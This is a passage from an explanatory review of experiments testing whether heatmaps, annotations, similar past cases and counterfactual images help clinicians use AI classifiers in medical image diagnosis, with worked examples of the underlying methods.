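The geneticists didn't like the heatmaps much. On a scale from −2 to 2, people in the heatmap group rated the usefulness of the probabilities at 0.54 on average and that of the heatmaps at −0.44, and more than a third gave the heatmaps the lowest possible score. This is unusual, since Ud Din and colleagues found that clinicians often thought better of systems with this kind of explanation. Sümer and colleagues suggest that the maps didn't suit the task well. About 50 facial features are associated with the five syndromes, but the scores covered only three regions of the face, and the heatmap method didn't pick up subtle features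 well.

There was a weak positive correlation (about 0.15) between how useful people found the heatmaps and how much their diagnoses improved. This could mean that some heatmaps helped, or that people gave higher ratings to heatmaps that accompanied an answer they had decided to accept.

Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2025) tested increasing levels of explanation with 28 clinicians involved in breast cancer diagnosis, in *The impact of AI explanations on clinicians' trust and diagnostic accuracy in breast cancer*. More explanation did not always improve the clinicians' accuracy or trust.

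### Showing the heatmap before the answer

A heatmap might help more if people saw it while they were still deciding, before they saw the classifier's answer. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, used this order with 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones. Each participant looked for fractures and other abnormalities in three X-ray examinations of the arm, wrist or hand, chosen at random from a set of 21. They judged each image first without a heatmap and then with one made by Grad-CAM. After judging all the images in an examination, they saw the classifier's diagnosis and its confidence.

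The classifier had done well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of these 21 examinations. The researchers wanted to know how people respond to a system that performs badly on real patients.

| | Alone | After the heatmap | After the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examinations | 52.2% | 52.8% | 60.6% |
| Classifier right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| Classifier wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |
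| Abnormality present | 62.7% | 58.5% | 70.3% |

The heatmap made almost no difference overall, but it significantly reduced accuracy on abnormal examinations (p = 0.015). Students' accuracy on these examinations fell from 63.3% to 50.7% after they saw the heatmap, while qualified radiographers' accuracy fell from 68.4% to 64.5%. Students also said more often that the heatmap had changed their minds (23.5% vs. 14.3%).

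One likely reason is that a heatmap shown without the classifier's answer is ambiguous. A red patch on the wrist could mark evidence for a fracture or the area that led the classifier to report no fracture. Someone who had correctly spotted a fracture elsewhere in the image might then doubt it.

We can't conclude from the last two columns that a diagnosis raises accuracy by eight points compared with a heatmap. Participants judged single images before and after the heatmap, but whole examinations after the diagnosis, and by then they had seen every image again. The study also had no group that saw the diagnosis without a heatmap. Finally, 43% of participants used a mobile phone, which may partly explain why their unaided accuracy was so close to chance. The drop after the heatmap is more convincing because the same people judged the same images on the same screens.

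### Does a heatmap expose bad advice?

Supporters often argue that heatmaps let people check the classifier's reasoning. If a classifier reports pneumonia but the heatmap highlights the patient's shoulder, the doctor should realise that something is wrong and ignore the answer.

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this argument in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a randomised experiment with 457 hospital clinicians in the United States. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including their chest X-rays, and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some of the predictions they saw came from an ordinary classifier and others from deliberately biased ones, such as one that gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians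 saw only the predictions, and the rest also saw heatmaps. For a biased classifier, the heatmap highlighted parts of the X-ray that had little to do with the disease, so an attentive clinician might notice the fault.

The table shows how much accuracy changed from its unaided level in this experiment and in the study of geneticists. Sümer and colleagues chose their photographs so that the classifier was wrong on a third of them.

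| Study and advice | Change with the answer alone | Change with a heatmap added |
|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues, ordinary classifier | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Jabbour and colleagues, biased classifier | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |
| Sümer and colleagues, right answers | +19.0 points | +14.6 points |
| Sümer and colleagues, wrong answers | −21.3 points | −20.5 points |

Bad advice did considerable harm in both studies, and heatmaps prevented little of it. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, biased classifiers lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11 points, and heatmaps reduced that loss by 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The interval allows for a modest benefit, but even a seven-point gain wouldn't have offset the loss, so these clinicians would have done better with no classifier than with a biased one and a heatmap.

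The heatmaps did seem to affect how confident the geneticists were. When the classifier was wrong, confidence fell by 0.15 points on a five-point scale in the heatmap group and by 0.06 in the other group. When it was right, confidence rose by 0.41 in the heatmap group and by 0.30 in the other. Sümer and colleagues take this as a sign that heatmaps made people more critical of wrong predictions, but they warn that the margins of error are large. The extra doubt did not lead to better diagnoses. It might be more useful in a clinic, where an unsure doctor can order a genetic test. In the experiment, everyone had to choose a diagnosis from the photograph.

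Two of the photographs help explain why a heatmap can support a right answer without exposing a wrong one. The first showed a child with Noonan syndrome, which the classifier identified correctly. The heatmap highlighted the eyes, whose downward slant is a classic sign of the syndrome, and on this image the heatmap group improved more than the other group. The second child had Kabuki syndrome, but the classifier gave an 89.5% probability to a different condition, 22q11.2 deletion syndrome. The heatmap highlighted the eyebrows, which can have a characteristic shape in Kabuki syndrome. An expert on the research team noted that many clinicians may not know this, and that the child's nose resembled those of people with 22q11.2 deletion syndrome. Both groups were misled, and the heatmap group did slightly worse.

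Checking a heatmap is harder than the shoulder example suggests. This classifier relied on a sensible area, the eyebrows, and still made a mistake. To catch the error, the doctor has to know what the eyebrows should look like in each syndrome, and a doctor who knows this has less need for the classifier.

People may also pay no more attention to an explanation when the advice is dangerous. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024), put eye-tracking glasses on 19 intensive-care doctors in a hospital's simulation suite. The doctors chose a drug dose, saw an AI recommendation with four kinds of explanation, and then made a final choice. Some recommendations were deliberately unsafe, and the doctors looked at these for longer than the safe ones, but they paid no more attention to the explanations. How useful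 they said an explanation was also didn't match how much they had looked at it.

This is only indirect evidence about heatmaps, since the task was to choose a dose, not to read an image. An intensive-care doctor may also recognise a dangerous dose without an explanation, by comparing it with the one she had in mind. Still, people can't use an explanation to catch bad advice if they don't consult it when the advice looks suspicious.

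AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment with subtler planted errors. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart, first alone, then with AI advice, and finally with both AI advice and Grad-CAM heatmaps. The researchers had moved 30% of the AI's recommendations one category up or down a standard scale of suspicion without telling the radiologists. According to the news site, AI could mislead the radiologists and make errors more persuasive.

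This design is a hard test, because an error of one category is plausible enough to go unnoticed. But the heatmaps always came last, so any effect they had is mixed up with the effects of practice and familiarity. The study also had only six readers, and in their review, Ud Din and colleagues rated every study with fewer than ten clinicians as at high risk of bias, however well designed.

### Does the design of the heatmap matter?

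Doctors might gain more from better heatmaps. In *Evidence-based XAI*, Famiglini, Campagner and colleagues (2024) tested two heatmap design choices that developers usually make by habit. Doctors looked for fractures in 18 X-ray images of vertebrae, with the help of a classifier and several versions of its heatmap.

The first choice was which layer of the network to build the map from. Developers normally use the last convolutional layer, as in Grad-CAM. Famiglini and colleagues compared maps from a higher layer with maps from a lower one, which highlighted smaller parts of the vertebra. Doctors were more accurate with the lower-layer maps, and the difference was greatest among experienced doctors. A fracture can be a small break in the edge of a bone, so a map that colours half the vertebra does little to help an expert find it.

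The second choice was whether the colours should depend on the classifier's answer. Doctors at every level of experience were more accurate with the traditional colours, which usually run from blue to red whatever the answer is. A doctor in an earlier study had suggested changing the colours with the answer, so that a user could see at a glance whether the map belonged to "fracture" or "no fracture". This could help with the ambiguity that may have confused the student radiographers. The doctors may have done better with the traditional colours partly because they were familiar, in which case the new colours might do better after some practice.

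The results suggest that some of the disappointing experiments used needlessly poor heatmaps. However, these results only compare heatmaps with each other, and the best heatmap can still be no better than the classifier's answer alone. They also seem to conflict with Müller's review, which found that the method used to make the heatmap had surprisingly little influence on performance. The review covers many more studies, but those studies differed in so many other ways that it could easily have missed the effect of a design choice that matters for one task.

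Famiglini and colleagues also propose a ten-level ranking of evidence about explanations, from expert opinion at the bottom to reviews of several experiments with real practitioners at the top. An experiment in which doctors judge old cases in a simulated setting ranks fourth at best, and most of the experiments described here, including their own, are of this kind. The second level requires a randomised experiment in which practitioners use the system on new patients at work.

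### Boxes and outlines are predictions

Some of the most favourable results attributed to visual explanations come from systems that draw a box or outline around an abnormality. These are a different kind of output from heatmaps, although the two can look much alike on a screen and researchers often call both explanations.

A heatmap estimates which parts of an image influenced the classifier's answer, while a detector's box is itself an answer, meaning "there is a nodule here". Developers typically train a detector on images in which experts have marked the abnormalities, so it can learn about location directly. A classifier trained only on the labels "nodule" and "no nodule" can't do this because those labels don't include locations.

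We therefore check a box by whether the patient has a nodule there, but we have to check a heatmap against the classifier, as the covering tests do. A heatmap that highlights a metal marker is correct if the classifier relied on it, but a box drawn there would be a mistake.

Detectors and heatmaps also differ when the patient is healthy. A detector leaves the image unmarked if it finds no nodule. But software can produce a heatmap for the answer "no nodule" as well as for "nodule", and some part of the healthy lung will then be the brightest.

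An experiment that compares a classifier's answer alone with the same answer plus a box on the image tests whether people benefit from a second, more specific prediction. Doctors may well benefit, because the box shows them where to look. But that result wouldn't show that they benefit from knowing how the classifier reached its answer.

qER, a commercial detector, lists the abnormalities it finds on a CT scan of the head and marks them on the relevant slices. In a study by Novak (2026), clinicians using qER correctly identified 89.7% of abnormal scans, up from 82.8% without it, but correctly cleared only 78.9% of normal scans, down from 84.5%. Whether the extra detections are worth the extra false alarms depends on how much worse it is to miss a bleed than to investigate a healthy patient. Because the study compared qER with unaided reading, we can't tell how much of either change came from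 the marks and how much from the list.

Marks on the image seem to help people who aren't specialists in reading it. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023) compared advice with and without a visual annotation. Accuracy was highest when the advice was annotated and labelled as coming from an AI, and doctors in internal and emergency medicine benefited more than radiologists. The comparison excluded a normal X-ray because there was nothing on it to annotate. All the advice was correct, so the experiment shows that annotations can help people accept good advice, but not what happens when an annotation marks the wrong place.

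A larger trial with brain scans did include wrong advice. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) recruited 125 doctors and medical trainees from ten countries. Each checked the same 50 CT scans for bleeding inside the skull in three separate sessions: one without AI advice, one with a prediction, and one with a prediction and annotations. The trial therefore has the prediction-only comparison that many others lack, and because every participant worked under all three conditions, differences in skill between groups can't explain the results.

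Annotations made participants less likely to reject correct advice. They also improved accuracy and confidence, particularly on difficult scans that contained a bleed. Participants, especially novices, rated annotated advice as more useful than the prediction alone.

Yesil Science's *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (2026) reported on the trial after its publication in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a right diagnosis by 1.84 (95% confidence interval 1.49 to 2.28). With it, a reader who is right 80% of the time alone would be right about 88% of the time. But this figure compares annotated advice with no advice, so it includes the benefit of the prediction itself. It also covers only cases where the advice was right, so it leaves out any harm the annotations did when the advice was wrong. Annotations didn't significantly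 reduce reading time.

Gaube and colleagues also concluded that rejecting correct advice did more damage than accepting wrong advice. This may be partly because the advice was correct on 80% of the scans, so participants had four times as many chances to reject correct advice as to accept wrong advice.

The trial is good evidence that marks on a scan can help doctors use correct advice. It is much weaker evidence for heatmaps, because Gaube and colleagues describe the marks as annotations. An annotation that points to a bleed is a claim that there is a bleed at that spot, which a doctor can check by looking, without knowing how the classifier works.

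## Does it help to show similar past cases?

Doctors can also check similar past cases by eye. If the classifier reports pneumonia and the screen shows X-rays from three earlier patients who had it, a doctor can compare them with the new one without knowing anything about gradients or feature maps. The idea is older than today's neural networks. *Automated Dermoscopy Image Analysis of Pigmented Skin Lesions* (2010) describes FIDE, a program that displayed a patient's skin lesion next to similar ones from an archive, each marked with a green or red dot for its biopsy result.

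A heatmap can't provide those biopsy results. Unlike Guo and colleagues' ideal reasoner, a real doctor knows only roughly how images relate to disease, so the confirmed diagnoses of patients with similar X-rays may tell her something new.

### How the software finds similar cases

Comparing X-rays pixel by pixel works badly, because shifting the same chest by a centimetre changes most of the pixels. Retrieval systems usually compare the classifier's internal representations instead. These are the lists of numbers that the network computes in its last layers, just before it produces the class scores. For the X-ray labelled "pneumonia, 0.82", nearest-neighbour retrieval would go like this:

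1. In advance, the software runs every X-ray in an archive through the classifier and stores its list of numbers with the patient's confirmed diagnosis.
2. It runs the new X-ray through the classifier and gets a list of the same length.
3. It measures how far the new list is from each stored one.
4. It displays the closest few X-rays with their diagnoses.

The choice of distance measure affects which cases appear. Suppose each list had only two numbers, and the new X-ray's list was (3, 4), patient A's was (6, 8) and patient B's was (4, 3). The straight-line distance is 5 to A and about 1.4 to B, so B is the nearest neighbour. Cosine similarity, *a*·*b* / (|*a*||*b*|), ignores the magnitudes of the lists and compares only their directions. It is 1 for A, the highest possible value, and 0.96 for B, so A is nearer by this measure.

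Now suppose three of the five nearest patients had pneumonia and two had heart failure. Patients whose X-rays the classifier treats as similar to this one have turned out to have either disease, so the doctor has a reason to look for signs that distinguish the two, or to order another test. She shouldn't conclude that this patient has pneumonia just because most of the five did. But the mixture doesn't show that 0.82 is too high. If 82% of such patients have pneumonia, a random group of five would still include three or fewer with the disease about 22% of the time.

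Retrieving more cases gives a steadier percentage, but the extra cases resemble the patient less. *Definition of an automated Content-Based Image Retrieval (CBIR) system* (2009) notes that a longer list of skin images is more likely to include look-alikes with a different diagnosis. An interface can show both the individual cases and a summary of a larger group. *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (Suresh, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) describes one that does this for heart traces.

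Counting the labels of the retrieved cases can help the doctor only if the software searches the whole archive without regard to class. Some systems search only the predicted class, so if the prediction is pneumonia, every retrieved patient had pneumonia, whatever the new patient has. Others retrieve the same number of cases from each class. With either of these rules, the doctor has to judge by how closely the retrieved images resemble the new one.

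She also needs to know whether the labels are confirmed diagnoses or the classifier's own answers. X-rays with nearly identical internal numbers get nearly identical scores, so the classifier will usually give the neighbours the same answer as the new patient, even when that answer is wrong. Confirmed diagnoses are better evidence, but they are weaker evidence if the neighbours come from the training data, because the network was trained in a way that pushed it to group those X-rays by diagnosis.

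### Prototypes and influential cases

A nearest-neighbour search finds similar cases after the classifier has answered, and those cases may have had little to do with the answer. Prototype networks instead use comparisons with past cases to calculate the answer. ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues introduced in 2019, learns typical image patches during training, such as a cloudy area from one pneumonia patient's lung. It measures how closely some part of a new image resembles each patch, multiplies each similarity by a learned weight, and adds the results. If a new X-ray had a similarity of 0.9 to a patch with weight 2 and 0.3 to a patch with weight 1, its pneumonia score would be 2.1 before conversion to a probability.

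The classifier used these similarities, so the explanation is faithful, while retrieved neighbours may not be. But a faithful explanation isn't necessarily safe. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study of six clinicians by Gallée and colleagues (2024), in which prototypes and scores for named features raised the clinicians' confidence in wrong answers as well as right ones.

Influence functions answer a different question: how would the score for this patient change if a particular X-ray had been left out of the training data? Retraining the network without each X-ray in turn would take far too long, so Koh and Liang (2017) estimated the change from gradients. With *n* training examples, removing example *z* changes the score *s* for a new image *x* by about

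(1/*n*) ∇*s*(*x*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

Here *L*(*z*) is the network's error on *z*, the gradients are with respect to the network's weights, and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training error. The last two factors, divided by *n*, estimate how the weights would change if the network were trained without *z*, and the first factor converts that into a change in the score.

To see how the estimate works, suppose the model is a single number, the average of 100 training values, and that average is 5. If we remove a value of 14, the formula predicts a change of (5 − 14)/100 = −0.09, and the true change is −0.091. The estimate is rougher for large networks.

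The training X-ray that most influenced the classifier's score may look nothing like the patient's. It might be one that somebody mislabelled "no pneumonia", which kept the score lower than it should have been. Finding it is useful to a developer looking for bad training data, but it's less clear what a doctor should do with it. There is also little evidence about how people make decisions with either influence functions or ProtoPNet. Ud Din and colleagues counted 101 uses of explanation methods across the 51 studies in their review, and each of these two methods accounted for two.

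### Similar images compared with heatmaps

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) compared nearest neighbours directly with heatmaps. They recruited 320 laypeople online. Half judged a classifier's labels for photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of animals and objects, and half judged its labels for dog breeds. Each person saw a photograph with the classifier's label and confidence score, and decided whether the label was right.

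One group saw no heatmaps or training photographs. The other groups also saw either one of three kinds of heatmap or the three nearest training photographs with the same label, measured by straight-line distance. Two of the heatmaps, Grad-CAM and extremal perturbation, explained the classifier. Extremal perturbation searches for the pixels that best preserve the classifier's score. The third heatmap came from separate software that highlights the most prominent object without using the classifier.

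| What people saw with the label | Correct on ImageNet | Correct on dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Score and Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Score and extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Score and prominent-object map | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Score and three similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people shown similar photographs did significantly better than those shown Grad-CAM or the prominent-object map. They outperformed people shown only the confidence score by about as much, but Nguyen and colleagues don't list that difference as significant. Before every question, all participants saw a definition of the label and three randomly chosen photographs of that class, so the similar photographs had to improve on these examples to show a benefit.

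On dogs, by contrast, people shown similar photographs did significantly worse than those shown only the confidence score. This is partly due to the choice of images. The classifier was wrong on two thirds of them, and the researchers had altered half of those to fool it. Someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, more than any group scored on dogs. Most of the explanations made people accept more labels, which tends to lower accuracy when most labels are wrong.

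Nguyen and colleagues also estimated what accuracy would be on unaltered photographs, with right and wrong labels in their usual proportions. On dogs, people shown similar photographs were the most accurate, at 82.9%. Software that accepted any label above a confidence cutoff scored 81.1%, and people shown heatmaps or only the confidence score did worse than the software. On ImageNet, people shown similar photographs were about four percentage points more accurate than people shown only the confidence score, and people shown heatmaps were roughly two to four points more accurate.

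The individual images suggest why the two tasks differed. In one ImageNet photograph, the classifier had mistaken a bee-eater for a lorikeet. The three retrieved lorikeets had a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked, so a person who did not know either bird could see the mistake. When the classifier confused two similar breeds of dog, the retrieved dogs looked much like the one in the photograph, and people without expert knowledge took the resemblance as confirmation that the classifier was right. Similar cases help people catch an error only if they can see the difference the classifier missed. In an X-ray, a radiologist might see a difference that a medical student would miss.

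Nguyen and colleagues repeated the ImageNet task with 11 machine-learning researchers. The six who saw similar photographs were right 76.7% of the time, and the five who saw Grad-CAM were right 68.0% of the time. The difference is in the same direction as the main result, but one or two unusual people could have produced a gap that large. The researchers were also experts in the methods, not in identifying birds.

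Buçinca and colleagues' experiment with plates of food gives some further support for showing similar cases. People caught more of the AI's mistakes when they saw similar plates than when they saw ingredient lists.

### Typical and contrasting examples

Nguyen and colleagues showed only photographs of the class that the classifier had chosen. Examples from other classes might better show what it had confused. *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface* (Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook, 2019) tested two kinds of example with 1,150 users of QuickDraw, an online game in which a neural network tries to recognise what people draw. Some users saw typical drawings of the object they had been asked to draw. Microsoft's *Image recognition* describes the typical avocado drawings as those that "taught the system what an avocado looks like". Other users saw contrasting examples,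 which were drawings of other objects that resembled their own drawing.

When the network failed to recognise a drawing, users who saw typical examples felt they understood the system better and rated it as more capable. Contrasting examples didn't always improve people's opinions. Cai and colleagues suggest that these examples sometimes exposed the network's limitations and surprised people.

That could favour contrasting examples for decision support. Typical examples raised people's opinion of the network just after it had failed, whereas a doctor deciding whether to trust a classifier needs to see its limitations. But these results are ratings, and nobody in the game had to make a decision with the network's help.

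### Similar cases instead of an answer

Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues did measure decisions in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), which had 302 participants from 41 countries. More than half were qualified dermatologists, and most of the others were dermatology trainees or general practitioners. Participants diagnosed skin lesions in batches of 28, choosing among seven conditions, first alone and then with one kind of support. The classifier was about 80% accurate.

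Showing the four most similar images from each of the seven conditions, by cosine similarity, did not improve accuracy, whereas showing the classifier's probability for each condition raised it from 63.6% to 77.0%.

This result doesn't contradict Nguyen and colleagues, whose participants saw similar photographs in addition to the classifier's answer. Tschandl and colleagues replaced the answer with 28 small pictures, four for each possible diagnosis, and doctors had to work out which group matched best. These pictures were a poor substitute for seven probabilities, but the experiment didn't test whether adding them to the probabilities would have helped.

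Participants also spent longer with the similar images, averaging 16.5 seconds compared with 4.6 seconds for the probabilities. They enlarged few of the images at first, and fewer as the test went on. Tschandl and colleagues caution that a different design for the similar images might work better.

Showing probabilities can do harm when they are wrong. In a follow-up with 155 participants, the median gain was 9.5 points with genuine probabilities, but there was a median loss of 6.3 points when the researchers changed them to favour a random wrong diagnosis. The follow-up didn't include similar images, so we don't know whether people would have been better at resisting misleading images.

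In *Never tell me the odds*, Cabitza, Natali and colleagues (2024) asked sixteen orthopaedic doctors to diagnose X-rays on their own. The doctors then saw similar cases for each of the two possible diagnoses, with no recommendation, and gave a final answer. The researchers call this approach "frictional" because it makes the user do some of the work. They hoped that having to weigh both diagnoses would prevent automation bias.

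Accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. Ud Din and colleagues describe the improvement as significant, particularly for specialists, but Cabitza and colleagues themselves write that the support did not notably improve accuracy. Sixteen doctors are too few to settle whether it helped. If the change varied between doctors with a standard deviation of five points, the 95% margin of error on the average would be about 2.7 points either way, which is larger than the gain. Some of the improvement might also come simply from looking at an X-ray twice. The study compared the doctors with their own first diagnoses, so it doesn't show whether they would have done better still with the classifier's answer.

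The doctors became more confident, which Cabitza and colleagues count in favour of the design. But higher confidence is an advantage only if it rose more for right diagnoses than for wrong ones.

Newer evidence is encouraging but limited. In 2025, Cabitza's team tested a "judicial" version, which presents the case for and against a diagnosis, with ten clinicians. According to Ud Din and colleagues, accuracy was better than with a single prediction, and the clinicians' trust matched the system's reliability more closely. Only six studies in the review directly tested whether explanations protect people from a classifier's mistakes, and the two with positive results both came from Cabitza's team.

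Ud Din and colleagues conclude that example-based explanations have the most consistently positive results of any type. However, their category of 11 studies also includes counterfactuals, and the study they call its strongest evidence used altered images rather than real past cases. Haag pooled experiments from many fields and found no significant difference between types of explanation.

### When the comparison misleads

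Cases that the classifier treats as similar may not look similar to a doctor. If the classifier has learned to recognise the metal marker on one hospital's X-rays, the retrieved cases may all come from that hospital. A doctor comparing the lungs may see only that these patients had pneumonia, and some of their lungs will resemble her patient's by chance. If the lungs look quite different from her patient's, she can't tell whether the classifier has made a mistake or detected something she missed.

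Errors in the archive can also mislead the doctor. If 5% of the stored diagnoses are wrong, about 23% of five-case displays will contain at least one wrong diagnosis. The doctor sees a real patient with a definite label and has little reason to doubt the label. Even carefully built collections contain doubtful labels. Nguyen and colleagues examined medium-difficulty ImageNet photographs that people misjudged when shown similar images, and found that about 63% had a debatable official label.

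Showing real cases also means showing one patient's records to another patient's doctor. Tschandl and colleagues could retrieve images from a public research collection, but a hospital that wants similar cases from its own population has to use its own patients' records. Removing names may not be enough to protect privacy, since an unusual implant or a rare disease can identify someone in a small community. The hospital must also keep the images available for as long as the system runs, and remove a patient's case if they withdraw permission.

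## Does it help to show what would have changed the answer?

A similar past case comes from another patient, who differs from the doctor's patient in many ways. A counterfactual explanation changes the patient's own X-ray only enough to change the classifier's answer, for example by making a patch in the lower lung clearer.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactual explanations for people affected by automated decisions. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 a year but would have approved it if they had earned £45,000. The applicant can use this information without knowing how the bank's software works. A counterfactual gives new values for some variables that would have changed the score if everything else had stayed the same. Ideally, the new values differ as little as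 possible from the real ones.

### Finding the smallest change

Write *x* for the original input, *f*(*x*) for its score and *y*′ for the score we want instead. Wachter and colleagues look for the altered input *x*′ that solves

min over *x*′, max over λ: λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

The first term penalizes missing the target score, and *d* penalizes moving away from the original input. The number λ controls how much a miss counts. In practice, the software finds the best *x*′ for a small λ, then raises λ and searches again until the score is close enough to the target. This is much like training a network, except that the software adjusts the input instead of the weights.

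Suppose a lender approves a loan when 2*a* + *b* − 5 is at least 0, where *a* is the applicant's income and *b* her savings, both in tens of thousands of pounds. An applicant with *a* = 1 and *b* = 2 scores −1, so the lender refuses. If *d* is the squared straight-line distance, setting λ to 1 raises *a* by 0.33 and *b* by 0.17, which leaves the score at −0.17. Setting λ to 10 brings the score to −0.02. As λ grows, the changes approach 0.4 and 0.2, and the score approaches 0.

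Now let *d* be the total change, the sum of the changes in *a* and *b*. The previous answer has a total change of 0.6, but raising *a* alone by 0.5 also brings the score to 0. Income counts twice as much as savings in the lender's rule, so raising income alone gives the smallest total change. The advice changes from "earn £4,000 more and save £2,000 more" to "earn £5,000 more". Both are correct, and they differ only because we measured distance differently.

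The units matter too. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each variable by that variable's typical spread among applicants, then minimising the total. If savings (*b*) vary ten times as much as income (*a*), raising *b* by 1 counts as a fifth as large a change as raising *a* by 0.5, and the advice becomes "save £10,000 more".

They showed the effect of a poor distance measure with a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. One student with a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3 had a below-average prediction. With plain straight-line distance, the counterfactual that would have given him an average prediction included a grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally stops at 4. Grades cover a much narrower range than exam scores, so an impossible change in grades counted as a small one.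 With the suggested measure, his grade average stayed at 2.7 and his exam score rose to 34.9.

### Changing the answer without changing the facts

A counterfactual describes the model, so a change that would alter the model's answer may not alter the person's true condition. In another demonstration, Wachter and colleagues trained a network to estimate women's risk of diabetes. One woman would have had a risk score of 0.51 if her insulin level two hours into a test had been 154.3. A drug that brought her insulin to that level might not change her real risk by the same amount, or at all. Her insulin may be a sign of the disease rather than a cause, and the drug might also affect her blood sugar or weight, which the counterfactual holds fixed. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats the variables as independent and uses no causal model of the person.

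A loan applicant who earns £5,000 more may get the loan if the lender still uses the same rule by then, but she won't necessarily be more likely to repay it. Similarly, editing an X-ray can change the classifier's answer, but it obviously doesn't change the patient's lungs. The edit shows the doctor what would have made the classifier answer "no pneumonia", and she still has to judge whether the feature that changed is a good reason to diagnose pneumonia.

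### Making an altered X-ray

If we apply the formula directly to an X-ray's pixels, the software usually finds thousands of changes, too small to see, that reverse the classifier's answer. Computer scientists call these adversarial perturbations. The altered image is a counterfactual, but it's useless to a doctor. Wachter and colleagues recognised the problem and thought counterfactuals needed more research before anyone could rely on them for images.

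Newer methods use a second network, trained on real images, to keep the altered picture realistic. Latent Shift, the method tested in *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023), uses this network to compress an X-ray into a list of numbers and rebuild the picture from them. It adjusts the numbers to lower the classifier's score, rebuilding the picture at each step. These pictures form a short video in which the features the classifier used gradually disappear.

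Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *GANterfactual*, instead trained one network to turn pneumonia X-rays into healthy ones and another to do the reverse. Two further networks learn to tell the generated pictures from real X-rays, which pushes the generators to make realistic ones. Training also penalizes the generators if converting a picture to the other class and back doesn't restore the original, which encourages them to leave the rest of the chest unchanged. All of this comes from CycleGAN, an earlier system that doesn't use the classifier. Mertes and colleagues added a penalty for pictures that the classifier doesn't assign to the opposite class. On 2,972 test X-rays, 95% of the generated pictures changed the classifier's answer, compared with 38% without this penalty.

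But a realistic picture may alter more than the feature that decided the classifier's answer. The generator learns to make an X-ray look healthy in every respect, including ones that the classifier ignores. If the classifier relied only on a metal marker in the corner, the generator might remove the marker and also clear a cloudy lung. A doctor would see the cloudiness disappear and wrongly conclude that the classifier had used it. *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* (2026) subtracts the altered picture from the original, which shows everything that changed but not which change affected the answer. To find that out, a developer would have to undo the changes one at a time and run the classifier again after each one.

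The changes in Mertes and colleagues' pictures are also exaggerated. The researchers trained the generators to make the classifier certain of the opposite answer, when a smaller change to the picture might have been enough to change its answer. They think this makes the pictures clearer to laypeople, but that experts may find the changes overdone.

Researchers have tried to tie the changes more closely to the classifier. *CheXplaining in Style* (2022) applies a method that learns adjustable image features for one classifier. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) uses a database of causal explanations, which it builds from training images that the classifier labelled positive.

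Realistic images are difficult to generate. According to the review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), generated pictures of tissue can contain artefacts or break biological rules, for example about the shape of a cell's nucleus. The results for mammograms are more encouraging. In *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (2026), a radiologist with over 35 years of experience rated 70 altered mammograms and 30 real ones without knowing which were which. The radiologist often gave both kinds middling marks for realism, so some of the apparent faults may have come from the original images. But a realistic image can still misrepresent what the classifier used, so the pathology review recommends checking faithfulness separately.

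### Predicting what the classifier will do

Mertes and colleagues tested their pictures on 118 people recruited through the crowdwork site Clickworker, only eight of whom had any experience in health care. Each person saw 12 chest X-rays and predicted whether the classifier would report pneumonia. The researchers chose the X-rays so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. A slider faded each X-ray into either a counterfactual or a heatmap made with LIME or layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP passes the classifier's score back through the network and divides it among the neurons in each layer.

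People shown counterfactuals predicted the classifier's answers about 1.5 standard deviations better than people shown heatmaps. They also described the features it used more accurately, more often mentioning the cloudiness of the lungs, and were more satisfied with the explanations. They trusted the system more than people shown LRP did, but not significantly more than people shown LIME.

None of these outcomes measured decision accuracy. The researchers asked participants whether they thought each patient had pneumonia, but only to help them separate their own opinion from the classifier's, and didn't report how often the diagnoses were right. Every group saw an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether the heatmaps helped, hurt or made no difference.

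Counterfactuals may have given participants a large advantage in predicting the classifier because they always move the picture towards the opposite answer. If the lungs became clearer as a participant moved the slider, the classifier must have reported pneumonia, and if they became cloudier, it must have reported healthy lungs. The heatmaps showed only the evidence for the classifier's answer, without revealing what that answer was. Participants learned the correct answer after each X-ray, so they had a chance to notice the pattern. In decision support, the classifier's answer is already on the screen, so a clue to it doesn't help.

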